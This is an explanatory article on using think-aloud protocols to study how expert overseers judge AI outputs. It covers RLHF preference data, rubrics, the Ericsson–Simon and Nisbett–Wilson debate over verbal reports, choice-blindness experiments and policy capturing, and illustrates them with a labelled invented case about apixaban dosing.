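# Think-aloud protocols for studying how experts judge AI outputs

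## What a think-aloud study of an AI evaluator is

A think-aloud protocol is a transcript of what a person says when a researcher asks them to voice their thoughts during a task. Psychologists developed the method to study how people solve problems and make decisions. In the early 1980s Clayton Lewis, then at IBM, brought it into usability testing, where designers watch and listen as people use a program. Researchers have since used it to study readers, writers, translators and doctors. More recently, they have used it to study experts as they judge AI output, for example a physician comparing two chatbot answers or an engineer deciding whether to accept a model's code.

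Such an expert is an overseer, meaning a person whose judgement of an AI output is used to train, grade or approve the system. The terms "annotator" and "labeller" are more common in the technical literature, but "overseer" also includes clinicians who approve a tool without ever labelling its outputs.

### What overseers produce

Much of the training of language models relies on pairwise preferences, where an overseer reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes how these preferences are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant way of fitting a language model to people's preferences. Annotators rank outputs, and developers pool the rankings where several people judged the same item. Developers then use the rankings to train a reward model to predict human preferences. They use its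 scores to train the language model, making it more likely to produce answers that score well.

A reward model gives each answer a single number, r. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual link between those numbers and a person's choice: the probability that A is preferred to B is the logistic function of r(A) minus r(B). In symbols:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

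Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 for A gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. This penalty is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer 2 higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 lower. The calculation uses nothing else about the comparison, so a doctor who rejected B because it would have poisoned the patient supplies the same data point as one who rejected it for its spelling.

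Rubric scores carry more detail. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring an output. *WHBench* (2026), a test of language models on women's health questions, has 23 criteria in eight categories. An answer gains 6 points for passing one safety criterion and loses 5 for failing it, while failing one formatting criterion loses it 1 point. Raw totals range from −58 to +92 and are then converted to a percentage, so passing rather than failing that safety criterion changes the final score by about 7 percentage points. An answer needs 80% to count as correct. The finished rubric shows the chosen weights and threshold but not the reasons for choosing them.

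A rubric can also serve as the reward in training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a scheme in which developers buy a fixed amount of expert grading, distil it into named and weighted criteria, and check the result against the experts' preferred ranking. A language model then applies the rubric as often as training requires. The scheme is attractive because a person can trace a low score to a particular criterion, then inspect and correct it.

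A third product is the written critique, in which an overseer comments on a passage and developers use the comments to revise the output or work out what the overseer cares about. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft a rubric from reviewers' comments, use it to predict comments on particular passages, and revise it where the predictions didn't match the actual comments. On held-out passages, the average match with the reference comments rose from 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric to 4.93 with one. The two tasks with real reviewers' comments gained much less, from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. For the other seven tasks, the team had generated the comments from an existing rubric, so there was certainly a rubric to recover.

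Lastly, there are approvals, where the overseer accepts or rejects. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, call these "gatekeeper verdicts" and give merged code, granted patents and accepted papers as examples. A verdict on AI outputs can decide whether a system goes into use, and can also become the standard for an automated grader. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, physicians sorted 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an AI assistant into four classes of correct and incorrect response, and the automated judge's classifications matched theirs on 93.1%. If the physicians and the judge missed the same error, that would also have counted as agreement.

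### The reasoning that goes unrecorded

Most of these cases record the verdict without the thinking behind it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much is lost. The study asked 300 crowdworkers to judge 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, three people to a pair, on a screen that blurred all the text except what lay under the mouse. Annotators reread something in 54% of trials, and they disproportionately skipped the later parts of answers. An ordinary preference dataset records neither habit. The mouse data show where a person looked, but not what the person made of it. Annotators chose their reasons from a list of five, which included "More Accurate" and "More Concise".

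Some verdicts may have little thinking behind them, yet look the same in the recorded data as considered ones. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up a preference on the spot because someone has asked for one. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

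How much this matters depends on why the developer asked the expert. Coyne distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own views to new cases, those who supply independent evidence, and those who have some authority to decide as representatives of the public. An expert physician usually supplies independent evidence. Her verdict on a dose is useful because of her medical knowledge, so it is reasonable to ask whether she used that knowledge to reach it.

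AI companies now pay heavily for expert judgement. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in October that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and condensed matter physicists $170. Mercor, a recruiting firm, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). These experts are hired both to grade and to write criteria for good work. Companies buy the criteria from people who can recognise a good legal memo or financial analysis because neither can be tested by running it, as software can.

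Experts can write down only the criteria they can put into words. Spangher and colleagues estimated that written or programmed criteria capture at least 85% of shared preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Language models generated those criteria from past decisions, so the figures do not directly measure what experts could say if asked, and the researchers do not call the remainder tacit knowledge. Still, the gap is a reason to look beyond an expert's own list for criteria.

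### An invented example

In an invented case, a physician reads a question about apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, for an 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation who weighs 58 kg and has normal kidney function. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. The prescriber halves it if the patient meets two of three conditions: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a raised creatinine level, which is a sign of poor kidney function. This patient meets the first two, so her dose should be 2.5 mg twice a day.

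Both AI answers give the right dose, 2.5 mg twice a day. Answer A is long, doesn't give the dose until its second paragraph, and misstates the weight limit as 65 kg. The error is harmless for this patient, but a woman of the same age who weighed 63 kg would get half the dose she needs. Answer B is short and opens with the dose. The instruction is to choose the more accurate and complete answer.

| Time | Invented transcript | Code |
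|---|---|---|
| 0:04 | "Eighty-two, fifty-eight kilos, kidneys fine." | Case facts |
| 0:10 | "So that's two out of three. Two point five, twice a day." | Own answer |
| 0:18 | "A. Lots of background... two point five, there it is. Okay." | Dose check |
| 0:33 | (Ten seconds of silence with A on the screen. The researcher asks her to keep talking.) | None |
| 0:45 | "Um, bleeding, bruising, missed doses. Fine." | Safety advice |
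| 0:52 | "B. Two point five. Good." | Dose check |
| 0:58 | "If I'm on the ward at three in the morning I want the number at the top." | Presentation |
| 1:05 | "B." | Verdict |

This is a concurrent report, meaning speech produced during the task. If the researcher then replays the screen recording and asks the physician what she was thinking, she might say, "I went for B on accuracy. A was off about the weight." That is a retrospective report, which a person gives after the task, from memory or with a cue such as a replay.

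The training data would record only that the physician preferred B to A. Her choice is correct, and anyone who knew about the 65 kg error would assume she had noticed it. But her comments during the task suggest that she was responding to the position of the dose instead. That would be an implicit criterion, meaning a feature that affects an expert's verdict but appears in no instruction or rubric. One remark is weak evidence. A researcher could test the idea by moving the dose to the top of A and seeing whether the verdict changes.

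The two recordings do not show whether she noticed the slip when she made her choice. She may have seen it during those ten seconds and kept quiet, or she may have first spotted it in the replay and assumed it had influenced her earlier choice. This uncertainty concerns veridicality, which is how closely a report matches the thinking it describes. A report can fail by omission, leaving out thoughts that occurred, or by fabrication, adding thoughts that did not.

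Thinking aloud may also have changed how she did the task. The request to keep talking came while A was on the screen, and it might have distracted her from the sentence about weight. Saying her own answer aloud before reading might also have made her more careful than usual. Reactivity is a change in how someone does a task, or in the result, caused by having to report on it. Researchers look for it by comparing people who think aloud with a silent control, a group that does the same task without speaking.

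In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, two clinicians thought aloud in their native Italian while they judged explanations of an AI system's predictions about hospitalisation. The researcher was to interrupt only after about ten seconds of silence.

The last column of the table shows coding, which means sorting pieces of a transcript into defined categories so that someone can count them. Coding can take a lot of work. In the usability study *Clinical decision support system for child and adolescent mental health services*, sessions lasted from nine minutes to an hour and 33 minutes, and the researchers sorted 2,155 sentences under ten main concepts. One concept separated the patient information a clinician had from the information still missing. Coders also have to make judgements. The remark about three in the morning sits under "Presentation" here, but a coder could reasonably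 file it under safety, because a tired doctor can misread a buried dose, and that choice would change what the count suggests about the physician.

### Interviews, written reasons and printed reasoning

In an interview, people describe what they generally do. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, general practice trainees in Germany said they formed their own view of a case before consulting a language model. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one of them said. A recording of the same doctor at work would show whether this habit held on a particular case, but it would give little information about the hundreds of other cases the interview was meant to cover.

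A written justification is tied to a particular case, but its writer usually composes it for a reader after reaching a verdict, so it may contain the reasons that look most convincing. Researchers can still code it much as they code speech. For *The human-authorship halo* (2025), two people coded 98 pairs of short rationales from language models, with each pair covering the same two texts compared under two conditions. They noted each criterion, whether it favoured either text, and the phrases that supported their reading. If the criteria change between conditions while the texts stay the same, that gives some reason to suspect that the rationale followed the verdict.

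Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and this text can look much like a think-aloud transcript. But it is part of the output that an overseer may have to judge, and training shapes it along with everything else the model writes. Think-aloud studies of people cannot show how well the text matches the computation behind the model's answer.

Researchers disagree about how much to trust spoken reports. Some consider them valid data so long as people voice only thoughts they are already having and add no explanations. Others trust choices more and would infer an expert's criteria from a large number of verdicts. A third group, common in usability work, accepts imperfect reports, including explanations, because they reveal problems worth checking. For AI evaluators, the dispute comes down to five questions: whether talking changes the verdict, whether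 the talk is complete and true, whether it reveals criteria nobody has stated, whether it improves rubrics and reward models, and whether it shows where evaluators are fooled. Few studies have recorded AI evaluators directly, so much of the evidence comes from essay raters, software users and laboratory volunteers.

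## The case that people can report their thoughts without changing them

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University made the fullest case for treating spoken thoughts as scientific evidence. They followed the paper with a book in 1984 and reviewed another decade of evidence in its revised edition, *Protocol Analysis* (1993). They argued that people can voice what they are already attending to without changing the course of their thinking, but that asking them for reasons may well change it. This limit matters for AI evaluation because developers often want the reasons.

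### From introspection to recorded speech

Early psychologists studied thinking by introspection, in which a person observes their own mind and describes it. Some accepted only experienced psychologists as observers. *The Think Aloud Method* (Van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg, 1994) compares this to trusting a biologist to notice things about an animal that a layman would miss. But only the observer could see the evidence, so when two laboratories disagreed, neither could check the other's data.

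Experts' accounts of their own skill raised similar doubts. Ericsson notes in *Protocol Analysis and Expert Thought* that Alfred Binet found in 1893 that experts contradicted one another, and that John Watson, the founder of behaviourism, pointed in 1913 to mismatches between the strategies experts described and what observers saw them do. Behaviourists later rejected nearly all theorising about processes they couldn't observe from outside. In a much-cited 1923 attack on introspection, Karl Lashley accepted its use for a "preliminary survey" of a problem but wanted objective measurement to follow.

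A few researchers kept collecting verbal reports through the 1930s and 1940s. Karl Duncker recorded people solving problems, and Adriaan de Groot gave chess experts unfamiliar positions and had them choose a move while thinking aloud. Both treated the recorded words as data that anyone could inspect. In 1972 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon combined think-aloud protocols with computer models of problem solving. They tried to explain what each person said using a theory of memory and assumptions about what that person knew.

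Ericsson and Simon also accused the behaviourists of inconsistency. When a volunteer in a memory experiment saw the syllable "CEF" and answered "DAX", psychologists counted the answer as hard data, but when a volunteer in a sorting experiment said which rule he was testing, they dismissed it as introspection. Both are things a person said in a laboratory, and Ericsson and Simon asked what grounds there were for accepting one and rejecting the other.

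### What it means to call speech data

Ericsson and Simon treat a verbal report as data that a theory of the person's thinking has to explain, like a reaction time or an eye movement. They do not assume that the report describes that thinking accurately. They add that the theory must also explain how the person produces the report, much as a physicist who weighs things needs some account of how a balance works.

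A researcher begins by listing the ways someone could do the task and what each would lead them to say. A physician checking a dose could work it out herself and then look for a match, or she could read the answer's figure and consider whether it sounds right. In the invented apixaban case, she says "two point five, twice a day" before she looks at either answer, as expected if she had worked out the dose herself. The researcher can draw this inference without relying on her account of how her mind works.

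This also explains why they prefer some kinds of report to others. If a researcher asks the physician, "Did you check her weight?", she could say yes without remembering anything. If the researcher instead asks which facts she checked and she names the weight, the evidence is better, though she could infer from the question that she ought to have checked something. The evidence is better still if she mutters "fifty-eight kilos" unprompted while reading, because it is hard to see how she could produce the right detail at the right moment without attending to it.

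Van Someren and colleagues describe a study in which Ronald Hamel gave architects up to two hours to design a children's centre while thinking aloud. Hamel expected them to repeat a cycle of analysing a problem, proposing a solution, implementing it and evaluating it, although many architects thought of their work as an unstructured flow of ideas. He sorted their remarks into the steps of the cycle. One architect considered a water tap, moved to a tub that children could put their feet in, worried about the mess in winter, and settled on wanting "fun with it in summer and no trouble in winter". The transcripts clearly showed the cycles, as well as ideas the architects had dropped, which nobody could have recovered from the finished drawings.

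### How a thought becomes speech

The argument rests on a model in which the senses briefly hold new information. A person recognises some of it by matching it to long-term memory, which may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds, and the result enters short-term memory. Thoughts retrieved from long-term memory arrive there too. Short-term memory contains whatever the person is attending to, which Ericsson and Simon call heeded information. It has room for perhaps four familiar items, so new ones tend to push old ones out. The person can say an item aloud while it is there, but can only guess at anything that never entered.

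Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might think of "315" on the way to "765", and could say both numbers aloud. But when they add 3 and 4, they have no steps to report because they retrieve 7 directly from long-term memory. Likewise, a physician who reads "apixaban" knows at once that it is a blood thinner, but can't say how she recognised it.

Ericsson and Simon sort reports into three levels according to what has to happen between the thought and the speech. At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person says it. At Level 2, the thought is in some other form, such as an image, and the person has to find words for it. At Level 3, the person has to filter their thoughts for the kind the researcher wants or work out an explanation.

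| Level | Invented remark from an overseer | What she has to do first | Predicted effect on her judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Two point five, twice a day." | Nothing, since she worked out the dose in words | None, not even on speed |
| 2 | "Big block of text, this one." | Put the look of the page into words | Perhaps slower, with some thoughts left unsaid, but the same steps |
| 3, filtering | "That's a safety problem." (The researcher asked her to mention only safety problems.) | Check each thought against the request | Her attention may shift towards safety |
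| 3, explaining | "B is better because it's more accurate." | Find or construct a reason | The steps may change, and so may the verdict |

In classic thinking aloud, people keep to Levels 1 and 2, speaking only the thoughts they are already having. The memory model predicts that saying words already in mind needs no extra attention. It predicts that finding words for an image takes time and a little capacity, so a person may slow down or skip a remark when the task gets busy. It also predicts that explaining a thought can change what a person does next, because an explanation usually needs information she wasn't attending to.

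Suppose the physician in the apixaban case had been leaning towards A because it looked thorough. If she were asked for a reason, she might reread A, find the wrong weight limit and switch to B. Her verdict would be better, but it would differ from the one she would have given in silence.

Asking an expert for reasons does not always change her thinking. If she was already weighing an output's accuracy against its length, saying so should have little effect. Ericsson and Simon suggest that researchers can also use the amount of change as a clue to what a person had been attending to.

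This reasoning risks being circular. If talking doesn't change the verdict, we conclude that the person was already attending to the information, and if it does, we conclude that she wasn't, so no result could count against the theory. The same problem arises in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998), a reply to a critic, Smagorinsky, who had published transcripts that seemed to show speech reshaping thought. Ericsson and Simon answered that the speakers were explaining themselves to a listener and so were not thinking aloud. They may be right, but their answer is convincing only if one can tell explanation from thinking aloud without looking at the outcome. Researchers can avoid the circularity by fixing the instructions beforehand and comparing people who follow them with a silent control group. Ericsson and Simon accept that test and say that the studies using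 proper instructions, including about 30 they reviewed in 1993, support them.

### The instructions

Because so much depends on the level of the report, the wording of the request matters. Ericsson and Simon recommend telling people to concentrate on the task and voice their thoughts without describing or explaining them to anyone. They also recommend simple practice problems, such as multiplying 24 by 36, because most people, and students especially, expect to have to explain themselves. Someone thinking aloud properly produces fragments such as "carry the 2", "fourteen" and "one forty four", which make little sense to a listener. Complete, carefully corrected sentences are a warning sign, because people who are thinking aloud mostly leave sentences unfinished and rarely fix their slips.

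The University of Edinburgh's *Think Aloud Tutorial*, written for usability testing, has a script in this style. The researcher asks the participant not to plan or explain what they say, and adds, "Just act as if you were alone, speaking to yourself." The researcher then demonstrates by counting the windows in their mother's house, and the participant practises by multiplying 120 by 8. If the participant goes quiet, the researcher says, "please keep talking."

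The line in the script that asks participants to mention the things they are looking for and the things they see on the screen is less safe. It does no harm if they mention only what catches their attention anyway. But Ericsson and Simon warn that people often don't attend to where they are looking, and must start observing themselves if they have to report it. An overseer who took the line literally might narrate her reading ("now I'm on the second paragraph") and read more methodically than usual.

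The reminder to keep talking is deliberately worded to suggest nothing about the task. *Talking About Thinking Aloud*, a study of usability practitioners, describes the traditional moderator as silent apart from such reminders. "What are you thinking of?" is the most neutral of the questions that van Someren and colleagues consider, though it still interrupts. "Did you check if the formula applies here?" is riskier because it can give someone the idea of checking. The equivalent for an AI evaluator would be "Did you check the dose?", which is close to an instruction to check it.

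*Investigating the Comparative Suitability of Traditional and Task-Specific Think Aloud Training*, a randomised trial in golf, compared traditional exercises, such as multiplication, with training built around the sport. Participants found the golf training significantly clearer, and the researchers suggest keeping the traditional exercises and adding examples from the task. An overseer preparing to judge medical advice could do the multiplication and then practise on a pair of AI answers.

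### The limits Ericsson and Simon accept

With practice, people become unable to report some of the steps in a task. Ericsson and Simon compare a well-practised skill to a compiled computer program. It typically runs about ten times faster, but its intermediate results no longer pass through short-term memory, so the person cannot report them. A novice may therefore be able to describe a step that an expert cannot. Experts instead say things like "I just saw that it had to be this", according to Van Someren and colleagues.

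Automatic thinking would leave experts with little to report, but by 1998 Ericsson and Simon were more optimistic about recording them. They wrote that expert performers do voice planning, evaluation and reasoning, and that their thinking has not become automatic. Both views can be right, depending on the task. De Groot's chess players had to find the best move in unfamiliar positions, which gave them plenty to think about. A cardiologist comparing two answers about an unusual drug interaction may be in a similar situation. On her two-hundredth routine question about blood pressure tablets, she may see the better answer at once and have nothing to report beyond her choice.

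People tend to fall silent when a task is demanding, so the transcript can contain the least detail where the thinking was hardest. They also tend not to mention a thought that leads straight to an action. Ericsson and Simon accept these omissions and quote Duncker's view that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

Memory also limits what people can report. A few seconds of different work can clear short-term memory, and the person then has to search long-term memory and may recall nothing or the wrong episode. Ericsson and Simon therefore want retrospective reports to come immediately after short tasks and to cover one particular occasion. They expect confusion when someone has dealt with many similar items. This is common in annotation work, where a person may judge dozens of pairs in a sitting, so an interview at the end of the day would be a poor way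 to learn what she thought about any one pair.

### How well judging AI answers fits

Thinking aloud suits the job of judging AI outputs in some respects. In many jobs it is awkward because other people are listening. A doctor who voiced every possible diagnosis would frighten the patient, and a chess player would give away the plan, so researchers have to recreate such tasks in private. An overseer comparing two answers often works alone at a screen already, so the recorded task can be almost identical to the real one. Much of the material is also text, and many of her thoughts about it will come in words, which favours Level 1. Images, charts and page layouts would need Level 2, and she would need time to find the words. A strict time limit on each comparison could force her to stop talking or judge less carefully.

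Some of this advantage could be lost if the employer listens. Van Someren and colleagues observe that experts may reason more rationally than usual when a psychologist is watching, because they know they cannot easily justify their routine answers. An overseer who thinks her client will hear the recording has a similar motive to sound thorough.

The fit is much worse when someone asks, "Why is A better?" This Level 3 question asks for a reason and for a comparison that the overseer may never have made in those terms. Van Someren and colleagues use almost the same question, "Why did you do X instead of Y?", as their example of one that calls for interpretation instead of memory. An annotator's written justification answers this kind of question. Ericsson and Simon's theory gives no assurance that the justification describes how she reached her verdict, or that having to write it didn't affect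 her later verdicts.

Having people choose from a list of reasons, as in the mouse-tracking study by De Langis and colleagues, is no safer. Ericsson and Simon object to fixed lists because the options may not match anything the person had in mind, and researchers can't tell from the answers when this happens. Someone who chose an answer because the dose was easy to find would have to call it concise, accurate, or something else on the list.

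One study in Ericsson and Simon's 1980 review resembles an overseer's work. In an unpublished 1975 manuscript, Tom Baranowski had psychologists make two series of clinical judgements from patient profiles. For the second series, some worked as before, while others talked as they judged and answered questions whenever the experimenter felt that a profile needed more explanation. Equations relating the profiles to the judgements fitted both groups equally well, but equations carried over from one series to the other predicted significantly less well for the group that had to explain. The explainers seem to have changed how much weight they gave each piece of information, rather than become erratic, and they took two or three times as long. Ericsson and Simon inferred that the questions turned quick recognition into deliberate reasoning. The study cannot separate the effect of talking from the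 effect of the questions, and it does not show which judgements were better. Still, a developer who adds a "reasons" box to a comparison task should allow for the possibility that it will change the preferences as well as document them.

If the job already requires annotators to fill in a box justifying their choices, then preparing a justification is part of how they normally judge, and they could think aloud while doing it without going beyond Level 2. The recording might show a physician settling on B in the first minute and spending the next two looking for an acceptable reason to write down. Similarly, an overseer whose rubric requires a safety score will be thinking about safety anyway, so voicing those thoughts should not distort the scoring.

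Questions about general habits, such as "What makes a good medical answer?", are a further step away because they do not refer to any particular occasion. Ericsson and Simon point out that people can answer them from their knowledge of how the task ought to be done. They make a similar objection in their reply to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose 1977 criticism of verbal reports drew partly on studies that asked people to generalise about their own thinking. Experts who write rubrics for AI companies face the same kind of question. Their answers can still make a good rubric, since a rubric sets a standard and need not describe anyone's thinking. But if a developer wants to know which criteria these experts use when they choose between two answers, their rubric is weak evidence, and a recording of them choosing would be better.

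## The case for trusting choices over explanations

Some psychologists doubt that experts can report their own criteria, however carefully a researcher words the request. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- People often cannot tell what caused a judgement they have just made.
- When someone asks, they sincerely name a cause that sounds plausible.
- A plausible cause can be the wrong one, and the explanation gives no sign of this.
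- Therefore, anyone who wants to know a judge's criteria should estimate them from a large number of verdicts.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected the best-known evidence for the premises in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their evaluations and choices. To explain a choice, people apply a general theory of what causes such choices, usually one they share with the people around them. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may just be giving the usual reason for enjoying parties. He may also be right, since these theories are often correct. Nisbett and Wilson warned that it could be "quite misleading" to ask people what had influenced them. The statistical alternative to asking comes from separate research on clinical judgement.

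### Explanations that miss the cause

In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four pairs of nylon stockings, chose the one they thought was best, and explained why. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have affected their choice, almost everyone said no.

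In another study, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being cold and rigid. Most who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. His coldness had evidently made the second group like these traits less, but those students said the traits had made them like him less.

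Nisbett ran a more elaborate test with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each fact had affected each rating. The researchers could compare these reports with each fact's real effect, which was the difference in average rating between readers who had that fact and readers who did not. They also asked observers who had not seen the file to guess what effect such facts would have.

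| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were accurate about what influenced their ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows academic credentials are supposed to count, but observers who hadn't judged anyone were just as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same common theories. They proposed treating an explanation as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. To apply this test to a doctor overseeing an AI, a developer could ask other doctors which features of an answer would sway a colleague. If their guesses predict her choices as well as her own explanation does, then by this test her explanation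 isn't evidence that she knows what swayed her.

People also reported influences that were not there. A power saw in the corridor had no detectable effect on how students rated a film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments are good evidence that such mistakes happen, but not of how common they are.

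### Did the questions ask for the impossible?

Ericsson and Simon reply that many of the questions were about information that participants had never paid attention to. A woman who read about the spilled coffee never compared the applicant with an identical one who hadn't spilled any. Only the researchers had both groups' ratings, so she could only guess how much the coffee had mattered. Their usual objections to "why" questions and delayed reports also apply to many of the studies, although the shoppers explained their choice of stockings right after making it.

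Ericsson and Simon also re-examined one of the older studies that Nisbett and Wilson relied on. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint afterwards. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention it, while those who said it came all at once did not. The hint may have passed through the minds of the second group too quickly to leave a memory. But that would not explain what happened when some people also saw Maier twirl a weight on a cord. The twirling did not help anyone solve the problem, yet all of them credited it and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

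The two sides partly agree. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and plan, and the intermediate results of their thinking, which is what classic thinking aloud records. Their criticism therefore applies to the physician's "I went for B on accuracy" but not to "Two point five, there it is", because only the first is a claim about a cause. Unfortunately, developers often want to know the cause.

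In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller called Nisbett and Wilson's position unfalsifiable. Nisbett and Wilson did attribute even correct reports to general theories that happened to fit, which makes it hard for a correct report to count against them. The comparison with observers partly answers this objection, because readers who were clearly more accurate than the observers would have been evidence against the theory.

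Smith and Miller's statistical criticism is more damaging. They reanalysed the job-applicant study and found clear evidence that people did have access to their own mental processes. Even without the reanalysis, the low correlations are weak evidence against such access. Each correlation rests on five pairs of averages, one for each fact, and a correlation of 0.14 from five points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Averaging also hides any individuals who knew what had swayed them. Smith and Miller recommended that researchers ask when people have access to their thinking, rather than whether they do.

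John Adair and Barry Spinner argued in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that the results are unconvincing once demand characteristics, the cues from which volunteers can infer what a researcher expects, are taken into account. Nisbett and Wilson concede part of this: shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have made them look silly. Adair and Spinner also thought the comparison with observers was confounded. Two people can give the same answer for different reasons, as when both predict rain, one after looking out of the window and the other after reading the forecast, so agreement between readers and observers does not prove that the readers were guessing.

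Newell and Shanks (2014) raise another problem with the stockings result in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. They suggest that shoppers worked from left to right and moved on whenever the next pair was at least as good as the last, which leads to the rightmost pair when the stockings are identical. If so, position itself had no influence, and shoppers who denied that it mattered were correct. But the shoppers did not report this rule either, and said instead that their pair was better made.

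In a commentary on Newell and Shanks, a philosopher argues that any reason a shopper gave was bound to be wrong, because the pairs of stockings were identical and there was no good reason to prefer one. He or she compares this to judging people's colour vision in the dark. People may report their reasons well when they have them. This is a fair objection to generalising from the stocking study, but it is less reassuring for AI evaluation, where an overseer may have to choose between two nearly identical answers from the same model and then explain the choice in writing.

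A more recent reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, an overseer might correctly describe how she compared two answers without knowing that the length of one had influenced her. I think this distinction is sound, but it offers developers little comfort, because a reward model will learn the influence of length whether or not the overseer knows about it.

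### Defending a choice nobody made

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment that avoids several of these objections. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

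People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. The figure rises to at most 26% if we count everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to spot than swaps between similar ones. People did better when they had unlimited time to choose, but they still noticed no more than 27% of swaps at the time.

Participants who missed a swap explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Three raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, scored them for emotion, detail and confidence, and found no difference between those for real choices and those for false ones. Some participants praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others described the face they had really chosen, saying they picked the woman because she smiled when the woman in the photo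 they were shown looked solemn. The explanations therefore contained both memory and invention, and a listener could not have told the two apart by how sure the speaker sounded.

Here the faces differed, so people could have had reasons for choosing, and they were asked about one choice they had made moments before. Johansson told the research digest of The Psychologist, a British magazine, that interviews afterwards had ruled out politeness as the reason people stayed silent about the swaps.

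The experiment still differs from a think-aloud study. People explained their choices only afterwards, while holding a photograph they had not chosen, and faces are hard to put into words. The experiment gives no evidence that remarks made while choosing would have been false. It more closely resembles a labelling task in which overseers see their chosen answer highlighted and then have to justify it. An overseer can reread the highlighted answer, find something good about it, and honestly report that as her reason.

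### Estimating criteria from verdicts

Policy capturing does without explanations. A researcher scores a large number of cases on several features, records a judge's verdict on each, and uses regression to find the weights that best predict the verdicts from the features. If the judge gives each AI answer a mark, the equation might be:

mark = b₀ + b₁ × accuracy + b₂ × length + error

The weight b₁ is the number of marks that an extra point of accuracy adds when length stays the same, and b₂ is the number that an extra unit of length adds when accuracy stays the same. The error term is the part of the mark that the two features don't predict. Baranowski's study of clinical psychologists used equations of this general kind.

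In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg fitted an equation to the judgements of each of 29 clinicians, who had read personality-test profiles of 861 patients and decided whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. He then compared the clinicians and the equations with the patients' actual diagnoses. On the whole, the equations were slightly more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. An equation applies the same weights to every patient, while a person gets tired or distracted and treats similar cases differently. The result suggests that the equations had picked up something real and useful in the clinicians' judgement, but it does not mean that the clinicians were adding up weighted scores in their heads.

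Researchers have also asked judges to state their own weights and compared these with the fitted ones. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, which mostly covered clinical psychologists making diagnoses and stockbrokers assessing shares. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that nearly all the studies found some agreement, more than they had found almost anywhere else.

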